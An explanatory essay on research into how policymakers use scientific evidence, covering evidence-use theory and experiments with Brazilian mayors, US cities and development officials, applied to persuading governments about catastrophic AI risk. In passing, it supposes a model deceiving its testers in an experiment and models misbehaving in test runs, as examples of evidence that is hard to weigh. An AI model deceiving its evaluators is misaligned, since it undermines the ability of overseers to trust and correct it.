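# How policymakers use scientific evidence, and what it means for persuading them about AI risk

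## How evidence reaches policymakers, and why AI risk is an unusual case

Researchers on evidence use study how politicians and officials come across scientific findings and what they do with them. The field took shape in the United States in the 1970s, after the federal government began funding social science on a large scale and people wanted to know whether anyone used the results. Political scientists, economists and scholars of science advice have since studied evidence use in many countries, though they still know the most about health.

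Since 2023, researchers, company staff and campaigners have brought governments evidence about AI catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale through misuse, accident or systems acting against human intent. The concern is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hardly any of the older research on how policymakers use evidence dealt with a danger of this sort, so anyone applying its lessons to AI needs to know what those lessons are based on.

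### What it means to use research

Carol Weiss, who had worked for years with the US government, thought social scientists were disappointed in their influence partly because they had too narrow an idea of what using a study means. Her 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven meanings. Later scholars, notably Pelz, built on her scheme, and according to *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, three kinds of use now dominate the literature. Instrumental use means applying research directly to a specific decision, such as adopting or ending a programme. Conceptual use means research changes how an official understands an issue, whether or not a decision is pending. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a position the official already held.

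Suppose a study finds that a school reading scheme has no effect. A minister who cancels the scheme because of the study has used it instrumentally. One who keeps the scheme, but comes to see poor reading as a problem of teacher training, has used it conceptually. One who already wanted the money for something else, and cites the study to justify cancelling the scheme, has used it symbolically. To an observer, the first and third ministers look the same, since both cancelled the scheme and cited the study. Asking them may not help, because officials who use research symbolically may not admit it or even be aware of it, as *Looking both ways* points out. The same difficulty applies to any claim that a report or briefing changed a law.

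Weiss expected instrumental use to be rare because it requires several conditions to hold at once. Someone must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it, and the issue must depend at least partly on information. Research must supply that information in terms that fit the choice, with clear and strong findings, while the decision-makers are still considering the issue. They must also understand the findings, which must not run against strong political interests. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) cites an estimate that evidence-based programmes received less than 0.2 per cent of US non-military discretionary spending in fiscal 2011. That figure covers only programmes whose federal money depended on a clear demonstration that they worked, so it understates the influence of research in general, but it suggests that findings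 seldom determine a budget decision.

According to Weiss, officials far more often use research to gain a general understanding of issues. Conaway, who has worked in both research and education policy, recommends an earlier Weiss article, from 1977, on this point. Some survey evidence supports it. *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* reports that, in the public health agencies it covers, staff who used research at all used it mainly to understand an issue, and more often used other kinds of information for specific actions. Weiss did not think this gradual spread of ideas was always good, because wrong and oversimplified ideas spread the same way as sound ones. She coined the word "endarkenment" for the spread of such bad ideas.

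Scientists tend to disapprove of symbolic use, but the National Research Council's committee partly defended it. The committee argued that once one side cites evidence, its opponents find that evidence harder to ignore, and over time more evidence enters the debate.

### Two communities, and the barriers between them

Nathan Caplan argued, also in 1979, that so many studies never reach a decision because researchers and policymakers live in two communities with different languages, values and rewards. Researchers gain by adding complexity and keeping questions open, while politicians need a lesson that is easy to explain and leads to some action, and they need it before the vote. Politicians speak in flat statements, so they may hear a researcher's careful probabilities as evasion.

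This picture explains less than it seems to, and much of its appeal comes from being easy to recognise. The National Research Council's committee observed that it yields a long list of faults on both sides but no way to tell which matter most. It also treats officials as a single type. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, which draws on a survey of more than 2,000 Australian policy officials and 126 interviews with public servants, found that some officials value and use academic work a good deal more than others. If officials differ this much, choosing whom to approach may matter as much as how the message is worded.

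The most complete list of the obstacles comes from Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers*. They searched for studies published between July 2000 and September 2012, screened 6,879 records and kept 145 studies, most of them about health, from more than 59 countries. They then counted how many studies reported each factor as a barrier to using evidence and how many reported it as a facilitator.

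| Factor | Studies naming it as a barrier | Studies naming it as a facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Access to research and its dissemination | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance and reliability of findings | 54 | 46 |
| Timing and opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 26 | 22 |
| Costs | 25 | 11 |
| Collaboration | 8 | 49 |
| Relationship with policymakers | 8 | 39 |
| Relationship with researchers or information staff | 8 | 37 |

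The last three rows are odd. People often credit a success to collaboration but rarely blame a failure on a lack of it, whereas they often blame bad timing for a failure but rarely credit good timing for a success. This may reflect how evidence works, or only how people explain their own successes and failures, and the review cannot separate the two. Of the 145 studies, 109 reported respondents' perceptions and only 11 reported observations of evidence in use. Where researchers were among the people questioned, they often outnumbered the policymakers. Oliver and colleagues acknowledged that they had counted mentions without weighting them, and they suspected that findings from very different countries looked so alike because the studies had used similar methods. The ranking is also inconsistent, since their discussion calls relationships and collaboration the most mentioned facilitator, but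 their table puts access to research first.

So the review is good evidence of what people in the field believe, but weak evidence of what removing a barrier would do. The National Research Council's committee had reached much the same view two years earlier, concluding that nobody had shown with reasonable certainty that any particular way of communicating or collaborating raises the use of science.

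### Framing, coalitions and windows

Kathryn Oliver, who led the 2014 review, later criticised the usual way of reading such lists. In *Evidence-based policymaking is not like evidence-based medicine*, Cairney and Oliver (2017) objected that the barriers literature takes medicine as its model. Clinicians share a ranking of evidence, with randomised trials and reviews of them at the top, and have wide discretion to act on it. Policymakers mostly do not share this ranking, and they have no duty to, since part of their job is to weigh values that no trial measures. Researchers who apply the medical model to politics overlook this difference and conclude that policymakers need better summaries and more training.

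Cairney and Oliver base their argument on the difference between uncertainty and ambiguity. Uncertainty is a lack of information, and more research can reduce it. Ambiguity is the existence of several ways to see the same problem. For example, people can see drug addiction as a matter for the police or for doctors, and better counts of overdoses will not settle the question. Policymakers have little time, so they rely on shortcuts. They use trusted sources and clear goals, but also habit, emotion and established belief. Whoever persuades them to see a problem in one way also determines what evidence they will ask for. Cairney and Oliver conclude that supplying evidence is not enough. Influential actors frame an issue, tell a simple story about it and build coalitions with people who may care little for scientific method. They also find out where the decision is made, which is often at several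 levels of government at once.

Cairney and Oliver acknowledge that this advice is risky. A scientist who exaggerates may gain attention this year but lose a reputation for reliability that took decades to earn. They offer no general answer to how far scientists should go in trying to persuade. Their case rests on policy theory, earlier reviews and 30 interviews with British and Scottish civil servants. They did not test whether framing moves officials, so there is hardly more evidence for the advice to persuade than for the advice to disseminate.

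Cairney and Oliver also note that most policy change is minor, and that new evidence and outside events seldom combine to produce radical change. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best-known account of when radical change does happen. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to regard some condition as a problem that government ought to address, perhaps because an indicator worsens or a disaster strikes. In the policy stream, specialists develop and trade proposals, often for years before anyone powerful wants one. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and a favourable political situation coincide. Some windows open on schedule, as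 when a law comes up for renewal, and others open because of a shock. Policy entrepreneurs, in Kingdon's phrase, are the people who keep a proposal ready and attach it to the problem while the window is open. Evidence can contribute to the problem stream or the policy stream, but it has little influence on the politics stream, so a very good study may go unused for a decade because the political situation is unfavourable.

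### Who carries the evidence

Much of the practical advice concerns knowledge brokers, the people or organisations that carry research to officials and bring officials' questions back to researchers. This second task distinguishes them from translators, who only put findings into plainer words. Think tanks often act as brokers. *Visual brokerage* divides the job into finding and repackaging research, linking researchers with users, and building both sides' capacity for later exchanges.

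A boundary organisation is a more formal arrangement. The political scientist David Guston set out three conditions for one in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000). It must give scientists and policymakers the chance to make things that each can use, involve both groups along with professionals who mediate, and answer separately to each side. An American example is the Health Effects Institute, which supports and reviews research on air pollution with money from both the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. It was designed to sit between regulator and regulated so that neither could easily dismiss its results as the other's. Guston and colleagues hypothesised that such bodies improve the flow of usable knowledge, and their five case studies made this plausible but did not test it. Even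 a respected body of this type can be closed, as Congress did with its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, mainly as a gesture of fiscal discipline.

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) distinguishes advisers who act as issue advocates from those who act as honest brokers. An issue advocate argues for a particular option, while an honest broker widens or clarifies the options and leaves the choice to the people accountable for it. Pielke regarded both roles as legitimate but objected to advisers presenting a political preference as if the science required it. He also thought advisers can limit themselves to supplying facts only when people share values and uncertainty is low, as when everyone in a building wants to survive an approaching tornado. Otherwise they have to take one of the two roles, whether or not they realize it.

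In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, the working paper behind a much-cited 2003 article, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue that officials listen to information only if it passes a threshold on all three of the attributes in the title. Information is salient if it bears on a choice the official faces at the time. It is credible if the official finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is legitimate if the official believes that the process behind it was fair and considered the relevant interests and views. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was credible but not salient. The parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions it covered and largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took great care over peer review in its early years, but developing countries still questioned its legitimacy because few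 of their own scientists were involved.

The attributes also conflict. Involving officials in the research makes its questions more relevant, but it may also make the answers look political and so less credible. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, the 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies. That is a broad base, but there is always some risk that researchers who know an effort failed will be quicker to judge that it lacked one of the attributes.

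### Measuring a change of mind

Case studies and interviews seldom show how far a given piece of evidence moved anyone. Experimenters can measure this if they ask an official for an estimate, show the official a study and ask again. The usual formula is

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study result

where w is the weight that the official gives to the study. Say an official expects a programme to raise test scores by 10 points, reads a study that found 2 and now says 8. The official has moved 2 points out of a possible 8, so w is 0.25, and indeed 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. A weight of 0 means that the study made no difference, and a weight of 1 that the official adopted its result outright. A negative weight means that the official moved away from the evidence.

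Whether 0.25 is too little depends on how much the study deserved. If the official's uncertainty and the study's error both follow the normal bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the warranted weight as

w* = (official's variance) ÷ (official's variance + study's variance)

If the official's initial estimate and the study's both have a standard deviation of 4 points, w* is 16 ÷ 32, or 0.5, and the official has moved half as far as they should. If the official was surer at the start, with a standard deviation of 2, w* falls to 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2, and the same answer gives the study slightly too much weight. Belief updating here means comparing how far a person moves with how far the evidence warrants. The formula can also reveal motivated reasoning, which is reading evidence to fit what one already believes or wants. An official who gives a weight of 0.6 to welcome results and 0.1 to equally good unwelcome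 ones is probably reasoning this way.

### Four lessons, and a subject that strains them

Four pieces of advice recur in this literature: using intermediaries whom officials already trust, timing the message to a decision, keeping it short and actionable, and being open about uncertainty. The short message is typically a policy brief, a document of a few pages that gives officials findings and recommendations on one question. The first three pieces of advice follow fairly directly from the barriers that Oliver and colleagues counted. The fourth has weaker support. It follows from scientific honesty and the value of a reputation for reliability, but Cash and colleagues warn that opponents of a finding will seize on whatever uncertainty its producers admit.

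Researchers have tested parts of this advice in experiments with Brazilian mayors, officials and politicians elsewhere, US legislators and climate negotiators. For AI, the evidence comes from cases in which a report, campaign or incident reached a government while much else was happening, which makes its effect hard to isolate. An official may notice a warning without believing it, or believe it without changing how they vote, so effects on attention, beliefs, public positions and law need to be assessed separately.

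Most of the research concerned health, education or tax, where a government can run a trial and count the results. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no comparable results to count. The evidence consists of arguments, laboratory tests and smaller incidents, and none of these gives a result in the same units as an official's estimate of the risk. If a model deceives its testers in an experiment, this surely bears on the chance of losing control of a later model, but the official needs a theory of how one leads to the other before applying the formula for updating.

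Experts do not agree on that theory. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest prize for the work behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe, while LeCun thinks the fear is misplaced. Economists use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Officials who judge a claim's credibility by the standing of the experts behind it cannot settle the question that way, because both sides can cite distinguished experts.

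Findings also go out of date within months. A test of one model may be a poor guide to its successor, which adds to the study's variance in the formula and lowers the weight it deserves. In the example above, where both standard deviations are 4, adding drift with a standard deviation of 4 between the tested model and the one now in use would cut the warranted weight from one half to one third. The usual remedy for thin evidence is to wait for more, but here waiting has its own drawbacks, a problem the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma.

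The companies that build frontier models run many of the most informative tests on them, decide how much to publish and have a large commercial interest in the rules that follow. Cash and colleagues observe that people discount information when they believe that interests shaped it. An official may see a company's reassurance as self-interested, and its warning as advertising or an attempt to burden smaller rivals. The Health Effects Institute faced a similar problem with the car industry, but anyone could buy a car and measure its exhaust, whereas outsiders can examine an unreleased AI model only if the company allows it or the law requires it.

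## Brazilian mayors told about research findings

The best-known evidence that research can change what a government does comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 of the country's 5,570 municipalities. The first measured how much officials wanted research findings and how much the findings changed their minds. The second tested whether mayors who heard about an effective policy adopted it.

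Brazilian mayors suit such a test because voters elect them directly and they have much control over preschools, sanitation and local tax collection. The researchers recruited them through the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association to which more than 80 per cent of municipalities belong. They asked 60 mayors what they wanted to learn from research. They then chose two policies that other researchers had already tested in rigorous trials and that municipal officials controlled, knew something about and cared about.

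### The price of a study result

In 2017 and 2018, at 14 of the association's meetings, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, each did a half-hour session alone on a tablet about early childhood programmes, which aim to improve young children's cognitive skills. Officials first estimated, in standard deviations, how much such a programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. As a guide, the researchers told them that an extra year of Brazilian high school is associated with a gain of 0.2. The average estimate was 0.42.

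The tablet then offered the result of one trial, picked at random from four, and showed only its location and number of participants. Two of the trials were small (130 people in Jamaica and 123 in Michigan) and two were large (1,420 in Colombia and 4,667 across the United States). Each official held 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and named the most tickets they would give up to see the result. The computer then drew a number at random. Officials whose limit was at least that number saw the result and gave up that many tickets. Their limit affected whether they saw the result but not how many tickets they gave up, so they had no reason to misstate it. The researchers set the number to zero most of the time, so 80 to 90 per cent of officials saw a result whatever their limit. Otherwise, the researchers could have measured changes of mind only among the officials keenest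 to see a result.

Officials bid 45 lottery tickets on average, and 99 per cent bid at least one. Hjort and colleagues used a side experiment with gift cards to estimate that 45 tickets were worth about $36, less than 1 per cent of a mayor's monthly wage. The officials were clearly curious about the findings, but they were bidding lottery tickets, and a mayor might be less willing to spend the municipality's money.

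The results also changed what officials believed. Those who first saw the large US trial lowered their average estimate from about 0.42 to 0.35, and those who first saw the small Jamaican one raised theirs to 0.51. In the updating formula, the average weight on the study was 0.37 for the first result and 0.26 for the second. Responses varied widely. About 28 per cent of officials did not change their estimate, 15 per cent moved away from the evidence and 13 per cent overshot it, although the tablet accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1, so rounding explains part of this. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials interpreted the results to suit themselves.

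Officials bid about 9 per cent more for the larger trials and gave them more weight, roughly 0.46 against 0.33. Whether that is enough of a difference depends on an assumption. The formula implies that

w ÷ (1 − w) = official's variance ÷ study's variance

If a study's variance depends only on its size, a trial with ten times as many participants should have a ratio ten times as high. The Colombian trial was 10.9 times the size of the Jamaican one, but the officials' ratio for it was only 1.8 times as high. The US trial was 37.9 times the size of the Michigan one, but the ratio was only 5.4 times as high. By this standard, officials underreacted to sample size. But an official may reasonably doubt that any foreign trial applies at home, however large its sample, and a weaker response to sample size makes sense for an official with that doubt.

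On average, this kind of doubt did not show up in how officials treated a study's location. They bid about the same for trials in Colombia and Jamaica as for the American ones, and gave them about the same weight, which surprised the researchers. Opposing preferences may have cancelled out. In a follow-up survey, some officials said they preferred the Latin American and Caribbean studies because living standards there were lower, while others said they preferred the US studies because living standards there were higher. The researchers had no comparable Brazilian trial to offer, and the United States was the only rich country among the trial locations.

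Sample size affects how precisely a study measures what happened in one place, whereas location affects whether the same thing would happen elsewhere. The difference matters for AI because a test of one model may not apply to the next, just as a study from one place may not apply to another. If other officials resemble the Brazilian mayors, a report that a model misbehaved in thousands of test runs may impress them because of the number of runs, which makes the result more precise but doesn't show whether it applies to other models.

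### Forty-five minutes on reminder letters

The second experiment took place in late 2016, at a convention for mayors about to start a new term. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors of towns with 5,000 to 100,000 people and invited them by email and text message to a session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 received no invitation but could attend the rest of the programme. An experienced local instructor explained what an impact evaluation is and presented trials of tax reminder letters. In one Peruvian trial, a simple reminder raised compliance by 10 per cent, and one mentioning that most people pay on time raised it by 20 per cent. The instructor showed a template letter and took questions, and the mayors left with a printed policy brief.

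Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent attended the session. Surveyors telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited, and reached a mayor or tax official in 81 per cent of them. In the control group, 31.7 per cent of respondents said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third.

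That figure is the effect of attending. Mayors who turn up to a session on tax may care more about tax than those who stay away, so comparing the two groups would mislead. The researchers instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who stayed away. Working backwards from the scaled-up figure, the invitation itself raised adoption by about 4 points. Some 334 mayors attended, so the estimate implies that about 34 municipalities sent reminders because of the session. If the mayors who attended were otherwise like the control group, about three in ten of their municipalities would have sent reminders anyway, one in ten did so because of the session, and six in ten still did not.

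The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21. Mayors and tax officials, analysed separately, gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the researchers relied on what people reported by telephone and could not observe whether more residents paid their taxes.

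Hjort and colleagues think mayors adopted the letters because of the evidence that they were effective. Respondents in municipalities whose mayor had attended the session gave estimates of the letters' effect about 20 per cent closer to the 12 per cent figure presented there, and this held for tax officials as well as mayors. The researchers also consider other explanations. Mayors may only have learned that such letters existed, though nearly a third of the control group already used them. The session may have drawn attention to unpaid tax in general, though it did not increase the use of financial incentives for paying on time. A recommendation from the same organisers without any evidence might have worked as well, and the experiment cannot rule this out because no group of mayors received one. For anyone trying to persuade officials about AI, this is the most important gap, because it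 leaves open whether their money is better spent on stronger evidence or on an introduction from somebody officials trust.

The mayors who came were also an unusually receptive audience. Badin, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Politicians and Tax Policy*, analysed a questionnaire that more than 700 mayors filled in at the same convention. The vast majority already expected to make raising tax revenue a priority. They tended to overestimate how well measures for raising it would work, and 95 per cent believed that discounts for prompt payment would bring in more money. Among invited mayors, those who already believed strongly in at least one tax measure were more likely to attend the session, and right-leaning mayors were less likely to. The session therefore offered most of its audience a new way to pursue a goal they already had. Someone briefing legislators on catastrophic risk from AI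 often has to persuade them that the problem exists, and the legislators who accept the invitation are probably those already worried about it.

### Good results that American cities did not use

Officials may also fail to act on evidence they helped to produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to letters, emails and other messages. One trial compared a city's usual demand for unpaid traffic fines with a simpler version. City staff helped to design the messages, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. Two to six years later, the cities had adopted the tested message in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 per cent.

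The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 25 per cent of the messages that had no effect or a negative one, 25 per cent of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30 per cent of those with a significant positive effect. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17 per cent in the bottom third of trials to 38 per cent in the top third, but the difference could be due to chance. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of units like the Behavioural Insights Team, to predict the results. These forecasters expected a much steeper rise, from 13 to 49 per cent.

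Adoption depended far more on whether the city was already sending a letter or email of that kind. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of the 21 trials that only changed the wording of an existing message, but kept the message in only 6 of the 52 trials that introduced a new one. The forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to organisational inertia. A letter that goes out every year has a budget and someone responsible for it, while a new one ends with the trial unless somebody makes it part of their job. The gap was about as large for emails and other online messages, so postage does not explain it. It also appeared when the researchers compared trials within the same city, so differences between cities do not explain it either. The researchers did not randomly assign cities to have existing letters, so some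 hidden difference may remain, but a long list of controls did not shrink the gap.

Evidence did seem to matter when a city was already sending the message. In the 21 trials of existing messages, cities adopted 90 per cent of the versions with significant results and 45 per cent of the others, though the sample is small. When asked what would help them adopt successful messages, city officials ranked priority from their leaders first, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful.

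DellaVigna and colleagues then reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session persuaded about 42 per cent of mayors to use the recommended wording where the municipality already sent a letter, against 3 per cent for the other changes it could have prompted. The larger estimate is imprecise, and a different model also fits the data, so they present this only as a reasonable reading. If it is right, even in the mayors' experiment the effect depended partly on having a routine in place.

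### From reminder letters to frontier AI

Hjort and colleagues note that reminder letters were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously politically sensitive. Mayors could also order them without waiting for anyone else, stop them the next year and point to a measured effect, and they heard about the letters from an association they already trusted. A law requiring developers to pass safety tests before releasing a frontier model has hardly any of these advantages.

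An AI safety law needs an agency with specialist staff, and much of its cost falls on companies that can afford to lobby against it. Ministers who want investment may also oppose it. A legislator who is convinced still needs a majority, and even a national government has limited reach over developers abroad. Legislators can repeal the law, but opponents will argue that the country cannot regain a lead it lost to foreign competitors in the meantime. Supporters will answer that a catastrophe would be even harder to reverse. Both arguments have some merit, but choosing between them requires an estimate of the risk, which the two sides disagree about.

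The lack of a measured effect is harder to overcome. The mayors needed one number, the rise in tax compliance, which several trials had measured. An official considering AI safety tests has no such number, because no trial can measure how much the tests would reduce the chance of a disaster. The host is the easiest feature to reproduce, because advocates can change who holds the briefing without changing what they ask for. Legislators often hear about AI from companies selling it and groups campaigning about it, but a parliament's own research service or a national science academy could hold the briefing instead.

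Smaller requests are more like the letters. The table compares three requests: a written question to a minister, a committee hearing, and a rule requiring developers to report serious AI incidents to a public authority.

| Feature | Question to a minister | Committee hearing | Incident-reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Civil servants' time to draft an answer | Staff and members' time | Staff to handle reports; paperwork for developers |
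| Who can decide | One legislator, in many parliaments | Usually the committee or its chair | A legislature, or a regulator with the necessary powers |
| Existing routine | Yes | Yes | Partly, where a reporting scheme already covers related incidents |
| Likely opposition | Little | Little to holding it, more over the witnesses | Moderate, over what counts as an incident and who sees the reports |
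| Commitment | None beyond an answer | None beyond the day | Continuing, though legislators can amend it |

The question to a minister is closest, because a single legislator can ask it through an existing procedure. A hearing comes next, and an incident-reporting rule is furthest away, but only the rule changes what companies must do. It also doesn't restrict any product, and governments already require similar reports about aircraft and medicines. Adding AI incidents to an existing scheme would be like rewording a letter the city already sends, while setting up a new authority would be like the new messages that most American cities dropped. The reports would also provide some of the counts that the evidence on AI lacks.

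The easiest request may not achieve much. Reminder letters were easy to adopt and also raised revenue, but a parliamentary question is easy partly because it commits the government to little. A high success rate at prompting questions would therefore show that a campaign had gained attention, but would be little evidence that it had made anyone safer. Even the attention is hard to credit to the campaign without a comparison group. Nearly a third of the Brazilian control group sent reminders without attending the session, and some legislators would ask about AI without having met a campaigner.

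## Policy briefs and study results tested on officials and politicians

The Brazilian mayors received their policy brief along with a talk, so nobody can tell how much the brief contributed. Other researchers have tested written evidence by itself, sending people a document or showing them a few numbers and then measuring what they believed. In general, short written evidence leads readers without an opinion to form one and changes other readers' views only a little. Politicians often misread it when it contradicts their views.

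### A brief on crops and child nutrition

Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012), in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, reported what they believed was the first randomised trial of a policy brief. Their brief summarised a review of farming projects meant to improve children's nutrition, such as home vegetable gardens and crops bred to contain more vitamins or minerals (biofortification). The message was hard to act on because the review found little or no effect on children's nutrition, even though families grew and ate more of the promoted foods, and the studies it covered were too small to settle the matter.

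The researchers randomly sent each participant one of four documents. One group received a three-page brief alone. Another received the same brief with an opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, a nutrition expert who had co-written the review. A third received the same two texts, but with the opinion piece credited to an unnamed research fellow. The control group received a brief on a different subject, the Millennium Development Goals, so that the researchers could account for any change that came just from answering questions about nutrition.

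Beynon and colleagues emailed more than 75,000 people on their organisations' mailing lists, and 807, or about 1 per cent, signed up for the study. Four-fifths had a master's degree or doctorate, and most worked for aid organisations or charities. Half rated their own influence on government decisions about farming and nutrition at 2 or less out of 10. The results therefore apply better to development professionals who like research than to the officials who make decisions.

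Of the 807 volunteers who answered the researchers' questions before being sent the documents, 412 answered again immediately afterwards, 262 a week later and 233 three months later. Similar shares dropped out of each group, so the comparison between documents is probably still fair. But people who did not work on farming or nutrition were more likely to drop out, and too few people stayed for the researchers to say whether any change of belief lasted.

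The brief had its clearest effect on whether people held an opinion at all. Compared with the control group, it raised the share willing to rate the strength of the evidence by 27 percentage points for biofortification and 17 points for home gardens. The researchers found no effect for programmes that the brief did not mention, such as deworming.

Participants rated the strength of the evidence from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong). The table gives their average ratings beside the rating the researchers thought the review justified.

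| Programme | Rating the review justified | No earlier opinion: rating after reading | Earlier opinion: rating before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biofortification | 1 | 1.9 | 2.7, then 2.4 |
| Home gardens | 2 | 2.0 | 2.9, then 2.6 |

Readers who started without an opinion ended closer to the review on both programmes. Those who already had one moved 0.3 points towards the review's verdict on each programme, which was a third of the distance for home gardens and less than a fifth for biofortification. Even these shifts may overstate the brief's effect, because Beynon and colleagues reported no significant effect on average ratings across all versions compared with the control group, although their breakdown by version shows falls of 0.4 to 0.7 points for biofortification. In the journal version of the study, *What is the impact of a policy brief?*, Masset, Gaarder and colleagues (2013)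 concluded that the brief helped some readers to form an opinion and found no evidence that it changed prior beliefs.

Readers who had called the evidence for home gardens very strong found the brief more convincing than other readers did, but still kept their view. Some may have misunderstood the brief. When the researchers asked for its key message, some participants wrote that biofortification was a proven solution, although the brief had presented it as promising but unproven.

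The researchers also listed eleven things a reader might do next, from re-reading the brief to changing a policy. Immediately afterwards, people who had read the nutrition brief were more likely than the control group to say they would re-read it, send it to someone or tell someone its message. Haddad's name made readers keener to send it on. Participants more often reported following through on easier actions. A week later, 84 of the 141 who had meant to tell someone said they had done so, compared with 26 of the 99 who had meant to read the full report.

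These are participants' own accounts, though only about 5 per cent had claimed to know of an expert the researchers had made up to catch exaggeration. A bigger problem is that, after a week, people who had read the brief reported no more follow-up on average than the control group, and were less likely to have looked for other research on the topic. Beynon, Gaarder and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Passing on the Hot Potato* that a brief does not affect its readers in a linear way. Someone may forward it without changing their mind, or may come to a new view and not act on it.

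### Good news, bad news and error bars

The nutrition trial's short verbal scale could only roughly show whether readers changed their beliefs as much as the evidence warranted. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured this more exactly with 400 people, recruiting most of them at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies and development banks.

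Participants considered an imaginary programme, such as cash payments to families, in a place where 90 per cent of children were already enrolled in school. Each assigned probabilities to a range of possible gains in enrolment, which gave the researchers a best guess and a measure of confidence. Participants then saw the results of two imaginary studies. Someone who had guessed 2 percentage points might see results of 1 and 4, which average slightly better than the guess, or 0 and 3, which average slightly worse. The researchers chose between the two pairs at random, so the good and bad news were equally surprising.

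Participants responded more to good news than to bad. Good news raised the weight they put on the new results, the w in the updating formula, by about 0.17, and doubled the odds that they moved more than halfway to those results. But the data are noisy, and only 55 per cent of answers implied a weight between 0 and 1. When Vivalt and Coville kept only those answers, the gap shrank to between 0.05 and 0.08 and could have been due to chance. They found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, agency staff and researchers. But the policymakers started with higher expectations than the researchers and were surer of them, despite being less familiar with the programmes.

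Participants also paid too little attention to precision, which studies usually report as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. For example, an official might expect a gain of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and then read a study that found a gain of 6. If the study's interval runs from 4 to 8, its standard error is about 1, so the official should give it a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5, and revise the estimate to 4.5. If the interval runs from 1 to 11, the standard error is about 2.5, so the weight should be 1 ÷ (1 + 6.25), or 0.14, and the revised estimate 3.4. An official who ignored the intervals and gave both studies half weight would estimate 4.5 each time, which is more than a point too high after the less precise study.

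Vivalt and Coville's participants were more careful than that. In one of three analyses, they overweighted results with wide intervals by about 0.12 more than results with narrow ones, relative to the formula. In the other two, the difference was not significant. The researchers then simulated a typical participant who reads six studies of cash payments. This person would expect a gain of 4.5 points instead of the warranted 4.1, a negligible difference, but would be too sure of it, with a range of plausible values 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

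Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 participants to divide a small sum between cash payments, school meals and further research, after promising to carry out one participant's choice. Participants who saw wide intervals for cash payments gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments and 5.7 points more to research. The researchers roughly estimated that the cut would have been 14.5 points if participants had interpreted the intervals correctly. So participants disliked uncertainty and underestimated how much there was.

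### Danish politicians and a table with one right answer

School meals and vegetable gardens seldom divide political parties, so these experiments show little about how people treat evidence that threatens their politics. Martin Baekgaard and four colleagues studied this among Danish city councillors, who regularly decide whether private firms should provide local services. They emailed all 2,445 councillors in November 2014, and 954 took part. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* summarises the experiments.

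The researchers first asked councillors how far they preferred public to private provision, then showed them a small table of invented figures, such as the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools. One school had satisfied 84 per cent of parents and the other 75 per cent, but the table gave only raw counts, so councillors had to work out the percentages. Some tables labelled the schools A and B, and others labelled them public and private.

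Councillors tended to misread the table when the right answer went against their preference. Another experiment, about two providers of rehabilitation after surgery, varied how much information councillors saw. Their attitudes influenced their answers more as the evidence increased, even though it all pointed the same way. The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce bias. One possible reason for the result is that a longer list gives readers with strong views more to argue with. According to Aarhus University, ordinary voters did the same tasks with largely the same results.

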